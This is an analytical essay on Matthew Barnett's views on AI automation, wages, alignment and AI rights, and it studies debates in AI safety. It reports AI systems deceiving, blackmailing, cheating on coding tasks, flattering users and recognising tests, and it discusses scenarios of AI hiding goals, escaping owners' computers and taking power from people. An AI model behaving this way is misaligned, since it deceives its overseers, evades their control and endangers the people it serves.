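In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is $aAL^{a-1}K^{b}$. If labour's share of income, $a$, is 0.6 and capital's share, $b$, is 0.4, the wage is proportional to $A(K/L)^{0.4}$. If AI makes the workforce 100 times larger while capital and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by $100^{-0.4}$, or about 0.158. A worker on $60,000 a year would then earn about $9,500.

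| Change after the workforce grows 100-fold | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| 10 times more capital | 40% |
| 100 times more capital | 100% |
| Technology 6.3 times better | 100% |
| 10 times more capital and technology 2.5 times better | 100% |

The speed of each change therefore matters a great deal. At 0.8% a year, the average rate in the US from 1988 to 2022, technology would take about 230 years to improve 6.3-fold. At ten times that rate, it would take 24 years. Barnett thinks wages could hold up or even rise for many years because AI would speed up both invention and building. The near-term danger is that developers may add AI workers much faster than anyone can build railways and factories.

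He is more pessimistic about wages in the long run, because nobody can make more land. If land earned a tenth of all income and capital's share were 0.3, a hundredfold increase in both workers and capital would still cut the wage to 63% of its old level. To keep wages from falling, technology would have to improve with each further increase in workers and capital, and it cannot do so forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about $10^{129}$, which is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

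When people were the only workers, subsistence set a floor on wages, because the workforce shrank if pay fell below it. With AI, the floor is the cost of running an AI worker, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, meaning they give up less by doing it than an AI would. Barnett accepts that trade would still benefit both sides, but points out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a wage high enough to buy food. He allows that regulation, a preference for human service and distrust of AI managers could keep wages up.

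Other economists agree on the risk but not on where wages end up. In the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says wages will probably rise until automation crosses a threshold and then collapse. As long as some essential tasks need people, more automation makes those people more valuable. Once too few such tasks are left, labour is no longer scarce. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes instead that wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. In his model, average pay stays above its level before AI, although labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Output grows in proportion to computing power, so no fixed resource such as land pushes wages down. The two therefore disagree mostly about whether such a resource will become scarce enough to lower wages.

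### Who would receive the income

Barnett expects most people to gain even if wages collapse. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people would live on property income and government transfers, and that cheaper goods and medical progress would let that income buy more. They compare the change to the end of child labour, when families grew rich enough to do without their children's wages.

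In the Cobb-Douglas example, whether a person gains depends heavily on how much of their income comes from capital. With 100 times as many workers, output rises about 16-fold, and so does the income from each unit of capital. Someone who initially gets 40% of their income from capital sees their total income rise more than sixfold, even if they own no AI. Someone who lives on wages alone loses 84% of their income. A person would break even with about 5% of their initial income coming from capital, which supports the claim that a small holding could be enough to offset lower wages. But the calculation assumes that each person's savings earn the same return as other capital, and money in a bank account might not.

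People with no property would need transfers. Barnett and colleagues note that social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to 15–35% now. They calculate that if US output and tax revenue both rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year. That would cost about $40 trillion a year, which is more than the US economy produces today but about 13% of output if the economy were ten times larger. These payments are plausible if the government can still collect the taxes. In the example above, human wages fall from 60% of output to 0.6%, so almost all the revenue would have to come from the owners of capital and AI.

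The three founders do not think the rich could stop this. They argue in the essay that if the rich had that much power, they would already have abolished progressive taxes and cut welfare for everyone else. They also cite Qatar, where migrants do about 94% of the work and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month.

The LessWrong post *Water Above the Ocean* disputes the political assumption behind this. A government that does not need its citizens' labour has less reason to treat them well, so their prosperity would depend on the kindness of rulers or on the power of people who produce nothing of value. This is a serious weakness in the historical argument, because welfare states grew while governments needed workers and soldiers, and while workers could strike. Qatar shows that a state can support citizens who do little of the work, but those citizens belong to the group that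 holds power, and the migrants whose labour the country depends on do not share the benefits.

Barnett and his co-founders are most confident that citizens of rich democracies will gain from automation. In his essay on wages, Barnett says that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Automation could then leave them worse off, because they could not fall back on work.

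### Mechanize and its critics

The founders of Mechanize want to speed up full automation. In the launch statement, Barnett and colleagues described the potential market as the wages of the world's workers, about $60 trillion a year, including $18 trillion in the US. They said AI models were unreliable, poor at acting as agents and unable to carry out long plans. Erdil had cited much the same weaknesses in the podcast as reasons to expect slow progress.

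Mechanize sells its simulated workplaces to the leading AI companies and does not train models itself. It is starting with software engineering. A model attempts a task, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug, software grades the result, and the AI company uses the grade as a reward in training. According to a Mechanize recruitment page, the company has about 35 people, and one person usually writes each task and has to anticipate where a model will take shortcuts that a careful engineer would not.

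The announcement drew an angry response, as Dyos (2025) reported for Fortune in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Others objected that a group founded to study and forecast AI had ended up helping to speed it up. Besiroglu replied that wages would rise because people would be more valuable in roles that AI could not fill, and that people have other income if wages fall. Six months later, *Life after work* said that full automation would make wages collapse. Besiroglu's claim that wages would rise could hold while automation is partial, but not if the company achieves its aim of full automation.

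Barnett denied on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had misused charitable money. He wrote that he had never taken funds meant for slowing AI down, and that Mechanize would make no meaningful use of datasets, benchmarks or tools from his earlier jobs. A defender added that he could hardly betray a cause he had publicly argued against for years. Critics worried more broadly that donors would now hesitate to fund forecasters with varied views, in case the results helped to build more capable AI. Barnett's denial does not address this concern, since Mechanize's business plan is based on the same argument as the Epoch essay on broad automation.

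In *The future of AI is already written*, published in October 2025, the founders argue that their choice makes little difference to where technology ends up (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. As evidence, they say that inventors often make the same discovery independently, as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray did with the telephone, and that the Aztecs developed irrigation, currency and bureaucracy without contact with Europe. They argue that countries can give up a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one that brings a large and unique advantage, such as nuclear weapons. They conclude that full automation is inevitable because AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that only assists them, and that people should welcome it for the wealth and medical cures it will bring.

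In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects this determinism and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. The founders' own examples are compatible with this view. The fact that two people invented the telephone in the same year is good evidence that someone would have invented it, but little evidence of who will own a technology or what laws will be in place when it arrives. The founders also concede that societies can delay a technology or regulate its use. If so, governments might have time to set up taxes and transfers before wages fall, and speeding up automation would shorten that time.

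### From a "tale of AI doom" to a welcome future

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, criticised the October essay as a clever justification for doing harm in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, his collection of short LessWrong posts. A commenter replied that the founders had held similar views well before they started the company. Kulveit then quoted a 2023 comment in which Barnett had told a similar story of gradual automation and called it his "modal tale of AI doom".

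In that version, AI and robots go from producing 10% of output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire and hand over real power while keeping their official titles. At first most AIs are content to serve them, but the AIs' values drift, and eventually they stop listening to people and follow their own rules. People lose control or die out, even though nobody made a serious mistake in aligning the AIs and no AI deceived anyone. Barnett called this outcome somewhat likely and very bad, and said he was not sure what to do about it. He put its probability below 50%, mainly because people could use AI to foresee the problem and look for ways to prevent it.

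Barnett answered that his views had changed less than Kulveit thought, and that the story was still his best guess at how things could go wrong. He said he had been unclear in 2023 about the difference between violent disempowerment, in which AIs seize power by force, and peaceful disempowerment, in which people hand it over through law and trade. He said the first would be wrong and the second would probably be good or at least neutral. He hopes to help bring about the peaceful kind, in which AIs might hold legal rights and trade with people. Elsewhere he has cited his many public criticisms of AI risk arguments since at least 2023 as evidence that the company did not shape his views.

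Given that record, money probably does not explain his position. But his distinction covers only part of the 2023 story. People willingly hand over power midway through, but at the end the AIs stop obeying rules that still bind them, and nobody has agreed to that. By then people have no work to withhold and no real control of the government, so the AIs would hardly need force.

Another commenter asked Barnett about a case in which AIs break no laws but buy up farmland for other uses, leaving people unable to feed themselves. Barnett said that would be bad if many people died, but he expected so much abundance that providing for everyone would be easy. His essay on wages had used a very similar example, in which a growing population of AIs bids up the price of land until some people cannot earn enough to eat.

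## Why Barnett expects alignment to be manageable and favours rights for AIs

Barnett's hope for a peaceful transfer of power to AIs depends on how they behave once they have some of it. He expects developers to align most AIs, so that they pursue roughly the goals their makers intended. For AIs that aren't aligned, he proposes legal rights that would make trade with people more attractive than revolt. He has put the chance of AI doom this century at under 20% if there is no global pause. He attributes estimates above 80% to several people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He argues with them in much of his writing on alignment.

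### Value identification and GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 had made progress on the value identification problem, which MIRI considered hard. The problem is to specify a function that rates outcomes as good or bad about as people would. MIRI's researchers often illustrated it with wishes that go wrong. In a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the middle of a building but doesn't specify that she should arrive unhurt. Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

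Barnett pointed out that anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good, and that its answers are usually reasonable. GPT-4 also tends to do what users mean, even when their literal words would allow something else. He expected that developers could soon use a later model's answers as a value function about as good as a person's judgement. An AI that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent, so understanding alone is not enough for this.

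In Barnett's reading, MIRI thought it would be hard both to specify the right objective and to make an AI pursue it. He treated GPT-4 as evidence only about specifying the objective. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected AIs to misunderstand people. A year later he called his wording careless and restated the point. He said that around 2015, many people on LessWrong expected a general AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, and that language models do not usually behave that way.

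Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. In his view, the hard part is shaping what an AI wants, and the complexity of human values makes this harder because developers have more to get right. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. He saw a small reason for hope in language models but thought the opacity of deep learning outweighed it. Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early, but denied that they had ever treated language as a major part of the alignment problem.

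Barnett is at least partly right about the history. In a 2017 talk, Soares said the critical work was both to design a way for AI to learn values and to connect the system properly to the resulting objective. But this doesn't settle whether a model that people can question makes AI safer. One commenter said that a program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. Another replied that, unlike the stranger, a language model built into an AI would share the AI's knowledge and keep up with its decisions.

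The deeper disagreement is about whether training can correct an AI's preferences as well as its beliefs. A defender of MIRI's position argued that contact with the world corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. On this view, an AI that reasons badly about economics will probably reason badly about other subjects too, but it can be excellent at physics without caring about people at all. A critic replied that developers choose what to reward, so they can correct bad conduct as precisely as bad predictions.

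The critic is right about conduct that developers can see. But an AI with an unrelated goal could work out that pleasing its trainers will help it achieve that goal. It would then earn the same reward as an AI that shares their aims, so developers cannot use the reward to distinguish the two. A good value function improves the reward but doesn't remove this ambiguity. It might also fail when a powerful system searches for the highest-scoring outcome, because the system could find one that people would hate.

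### Using each model to align the next

In April 2024, Barnett made a broader case in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of his short posts, that alignment will probably be "somewhat easy". After dozens of hours of testing, he judged GPT-4 more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of people. He found that its judgement held up even in unusual thought experiments that were almost certainly not in its training data. He granted that GPT-4 could be hiding its real motives, but thought it more likely that good behaviour carries over to new situations, as it does in a person.

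For AIs smarter than people, he relied on the idea that judging work is usually easier than producing it. People should therefore be able to tell when a slightly smarter AI is acting badly, and penalise it in training. Once they have aligned that AI, it can help them judge a smarter one, and they can repeat the process for each smarter AI after that.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on ways to control AIs that may be unaligned, replied that by this reasoning GPT-2 could oversee GPT-4 through a chain of models in between. Researchers had tried something similar in experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's judgements. As Greenblatt recalled, the chain helped with chess puzzles but not with ChatGPT reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which answers people prefer. He accepted that a chain might work if every model in it reasoned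 carefully about what better-informed people would want. But he thought GPT-4 was not aligned or capable enough for that, and doubted the method would work even then.

These experiments test Barnett's proposal only loosely, because GPT-2 could barely hold a conversation, while the judges in his chain would be at least as capable as people and could investigate an answer before rating it. Still, the results undermine the assumption that success at one step will repeat at the next. If each model passed on 95% of what its makers cared about, only about 60% would remain after ten steps, so the chain is safe only if later models can find and repair earlier mistakes.

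### The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will produce AIs with strange preferences that nobody can predict, much as evolution produced people who like ice cream. They argue that such AIs would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the fullest recent statement of Barnett's view.

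Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison between training an AI and evolution. Natural selection can change behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They consider this closer to how a brain learns. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

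Their other main complaint is that the book offers almost no evidence from existing AIs, though an online appendix lists cases including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare and recognisably human. They accept that friendly AIs could all be hiding murderous plans, but say that a colleague who brings cookies to the office could be too, and that neither suspicion is reasonable without specific evidence of a plot.

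A LessWrong user's point-by-point response, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, gives some stranger examples. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it online, which is hard to attribute to an ordinary human drive. Grok's outburst followed a system prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, so it did not result from a deliberate attack. The user also doubts that human-like motives would be reassuring, since aligning an AI that had them might be no easier than keeping 1930s Germany from Nazism. The user adds that no current model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now.

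That last point weakens the cookie comparison. A colleague could poison the office today, so years of harmless baking are evidence of good intentions, whereas an AI that cannot yet win a conflict has a reason to behave well whatever it wants. But if good behaviour from weak AIs is no evidence of what they want, Yudkowsky and Soares need some other observation that could prove them wrong, and Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for one.

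The two sides also disagree about whether developers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that those methods must then work the first time on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues expect no such sharp boundary. They expect AIs to pass through a middle range where, like Microsoft, they are too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but cannot conquer the world, and where people can observe failures and correct them. They cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which OpenAI made its models much more controllable by releasing them and fixing problems. Gradual progress gives developers more practice, but at some point they must still trust a method with an AI that could defeat them.

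Events in 2025 and 2026 gave some support to each side. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and acknowledged that its pre-release tests had missed the problem. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). In both cases OpenAI made the kind of correction that Barnett and colleagues describe, and it caught the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra before the planned release. But the episodes show that a newer version can behave worse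 than an older one. Tests may also miss problems in a model that recognises when it is being tested, and the LessWrong response considers it likely that the best current models can do this.

Barnett has not softened his position. In a 2026 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, he described himself as one of very few people who have studied the arguments for AI risk closely and still work to speed up AI. He accepted that he stands to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky does, but thought people's social circles usually influence such opinions more than money does.

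### Why an unaligned AI might prefer trade

Many warnings about unaligned AI involve a treacherous turn, in which an AI pretends to be friendly while it is weak, then takes over the world once it is strong enough. In his 2024 summary, Barnett wrote that probably no single AI will ever be that strong. He compares smarter AIs to genetically engineered people, who might surpass everyone else in intelligence but would mostly pursue their aims through existing institutions. Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed that a worldwide treacherous turn was not very likely, but thought it likely enough to deserve serious precautions.

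Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, built a policy on this expectation. His argument runs as follows:

1. Within about a decade, AI agents will make long-term plans and act on their own, and some of them will have goals that people do not share.
2. These agents will appear before any AI can overpower humanity. People will be able to switch them off or alter them at any time.
3. An agent in that position has reason to hide its goals, escape from its owner's computers or ask for freedom.
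4. If people respond only with tighter control, each side will keep trying to outwit the other, and some AIs may strike first to protect themselves.
5. If AIs can own property, make contracts and sue, they can pursue their goals openly by working and trading, and would risk losing all that by rebelling.

He adds that the policy would cost little if alignment is easy, because aligned AIs could give their income to people. He does not want to abandon controls or grant every right an AI requests.

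The idea draws on *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They model the present legal situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Rights change the game by making peace more valuable.

A simple calculation, which is not in either work, shows what this depends on. Suppose an AI has a probability $p$ of winning if it attacks. It gains $W$ if it wins, loses $L$ if it fails, and gets $T$ from peaceful trade. It does better by attacking when

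$$p > \frac{T+L}{W+L}$$

If $W$ is 100 and $L$ is 50, an AI with no rights and nothing to gain from peace should attack when its chance of winning is above 33%. If rights make peace worth 20, that threshold rises to 47%. Rights therefore deter AIs with a moderate chance of winning. An AI that is certain to win will keep the peace only if trade is worth more to it than taking everything.

### Three assumptions behind AI rights

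The argument assumes that no AI, or group of AIs, could win outright. A critic in the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom* challenged Barnett on this at length, arguing that no matter what the law allows, an AI will look for deceptive ways to get what others refuse it. In the critic's example, an AI that wants paperclips can make more of them if it owns property, and perhaps more still if it also secretly releases a pandemic.

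Barnett replied that an AI of roughly human ability would get more paperclips by buying them than by committing crimes, because prison or deactivation would stop its work. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties fight because bargaining fails, and that different values alone are not enough to cause war. The critic answered that a bargain between unequal parties can amount to extortion. AIs could agree among themselves to take everything people own, then offer people slightly better terms than they would get by fighting, and those terms would get worse as people became weaker.

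Barnett accepted that extortion could happen, but doubted that it would leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. He said he would be content with a comfortable retirement. But the size of the economy does not determine people's share of it, so his argument also needs a reason why AIs would leave people enough to live comfortably.

The argument also assumes that AIs will keep needing human institutions. Barnett thinks people obey rules largely because societies have learned to make cheating unprofitable, and he expects AIs to learn that cheating is unprofitable too. The critic thinks most people also care deeply about the approval of those they respect. A legal system can survive a few ruthless people because nearly all police officers, judges and soldiers want to follow its norms. If nearly every AI were ruthless, it would be unclear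 who could keep the enforcers themselves in line.

Companies are a partial precedent, since organisations that mostly pursue profit still do useful work under the law. The critic replied that companies also capture their regulators and hide the harm their products do. People still run companies, and they have ordinary needs, such as breathable air, that AIs don't have. Thousands of copies of one AI could also share goals and coordinate better than any company's staff.

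Barnett concedes that people will have less power to retaliate as their work loses economic value. He thinks AIs will then have less reason to harm them, because people will rarely obstruct AIs' plans, just as hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans today. He gives three reasons people would fare better than wild animals, which humans often harm without meaning to. People can negotiate and make agreements. They might enhance their own abilities or upload their minds to computers. And AIs may protect weaker agents because any AI could one day be weaker than a newer model.

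The hunter-gatherer comparison supports the critic. Farmers and states drove hunter-gatherers off most of their land because they wanted it, even though the hunter-gatherers posed little threat. The norm among AIs is more promising, but it would protect people only if the AIs counted them as members of the same group, and AIs could protect older AIs while excluding humans.

Finally, the rights have to stay safe for people after they are granted. A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether capable AIs would soon own all the property. The article examines whether such AIs would have a lasting interest in trading with people, and it identifies conditions under which rights make matters worse. This could happen if a moderately powerful AI can use its rights to become so strong that it would lose little in a conflict and gain nothing from trade with people. In the formula, rights raise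 $T$ at first, but the property they let an AI accumulate can later raise $p$.

Reserving the power to withdraw the rights would undermine the policy, because rights reassure an AI only if people cannot easily take them back. Barnett has argued that promising to pay AIs is not enough, because an AI that people can deactivate may never get to spend the money. A government that grants rights too early may therefore have no remedy. Narrow rights for weaker systems would carry less of this risk, but would also give those systems less reason to trust people.

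### The moral value of unaligned AIs

Barnett also supports rights for the AIs' own sake. In his 2024 summary, he wrote that many physicalist theories, which explain consciousness by physical processes, imply that advanced AIs will be conscious whatever their goals. He also expects AIs trained on human writing to share many human concepts. He therefore gives unaligned AIs about the same moral value as people. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he compares AIs to children, whom parents allow to grow up and become powerful without any guarantee that they will share their parents' values.

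Barnett therefore distinguishes human extinction from the end of civilisation. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, whereas AIs that replaced people could continue it. He has said that human extinction would be a devastating tragedy but would not destroy nearly all the value of the future. Under total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total wellbeing, a vast population of happy AIs could even be better than a small human one.

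Commenters objected that nobody knows whether unaligned AIs would be conscious, or whether they would use their power to promote any conscious being's welfare, including their own. Barnett answered that humans have a poor record of promoting welfare, citing factory farming, slavery and genocide. This is a fair reason not to assume that human control guarantees a good future, but the uncertainty about AIs is also a reason to study them before giving them power. As Greenblatt pointed out, even someone who prefers AI values to human ones might do more good by improving AI values than by creating AIs sooner.

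### Regulation and the cost of delay

Barnett opposes heavy regulation partly because he expects governments to regulate AI strongly without encouragement. In the 2024 summary he said he could hardly name a technology that society clearly underregulates. Greenblatt gave synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, as examples. He also thought there was about a 3% chance that AI would speed up AI research tenfold within the year, and that the risk of a foreign power stealing such a system was enough to justify strict security rules.

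Barnett's main objection to a pause is that advanced AI could speed up medicine, so people would die waiting for it. One commenter replied that AI will probably change the world irreversibly, so extra time to study it is valuable. The commenter thought that making a utopia 2% more likely than a mediocre future matters far more than reaching utopia ten years sooner. Barnett answered that the same reasoning would have delayed the industrial revolution. Another commenter thought a delay might have been wise if people could have learned something useful from it, and that a good outcome does not prove that caution was a mistake.

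Greenblatt estimated that reaching advanced AI a year earlier would increase the resources available to future civilisation by about one part in 10 billion. For anyone who cares mainly about the distant future, even a tiny improvement in how AI turns out would outweigh that gain. Barnett doubts that anyone can predictably affect the world billions of years from now, so he gives more weight to people alive today.

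Even on those terms, the case against a short pause is weaker than it looks. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a one-year pause would save more of today's people than would die because of the delay, provided it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, for example from 20% to below 19.25%. Barnett can reasonably oppose a pause if he expects a smaller reduction, and his view that developers learn by releasing and correcting models gives him some reason to expect one.

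Barnett doesn't think he would accept a 40-percentage-point increase in the chance of human extinction in exchange for curing ageing. He did not say how large an increase he would accept.
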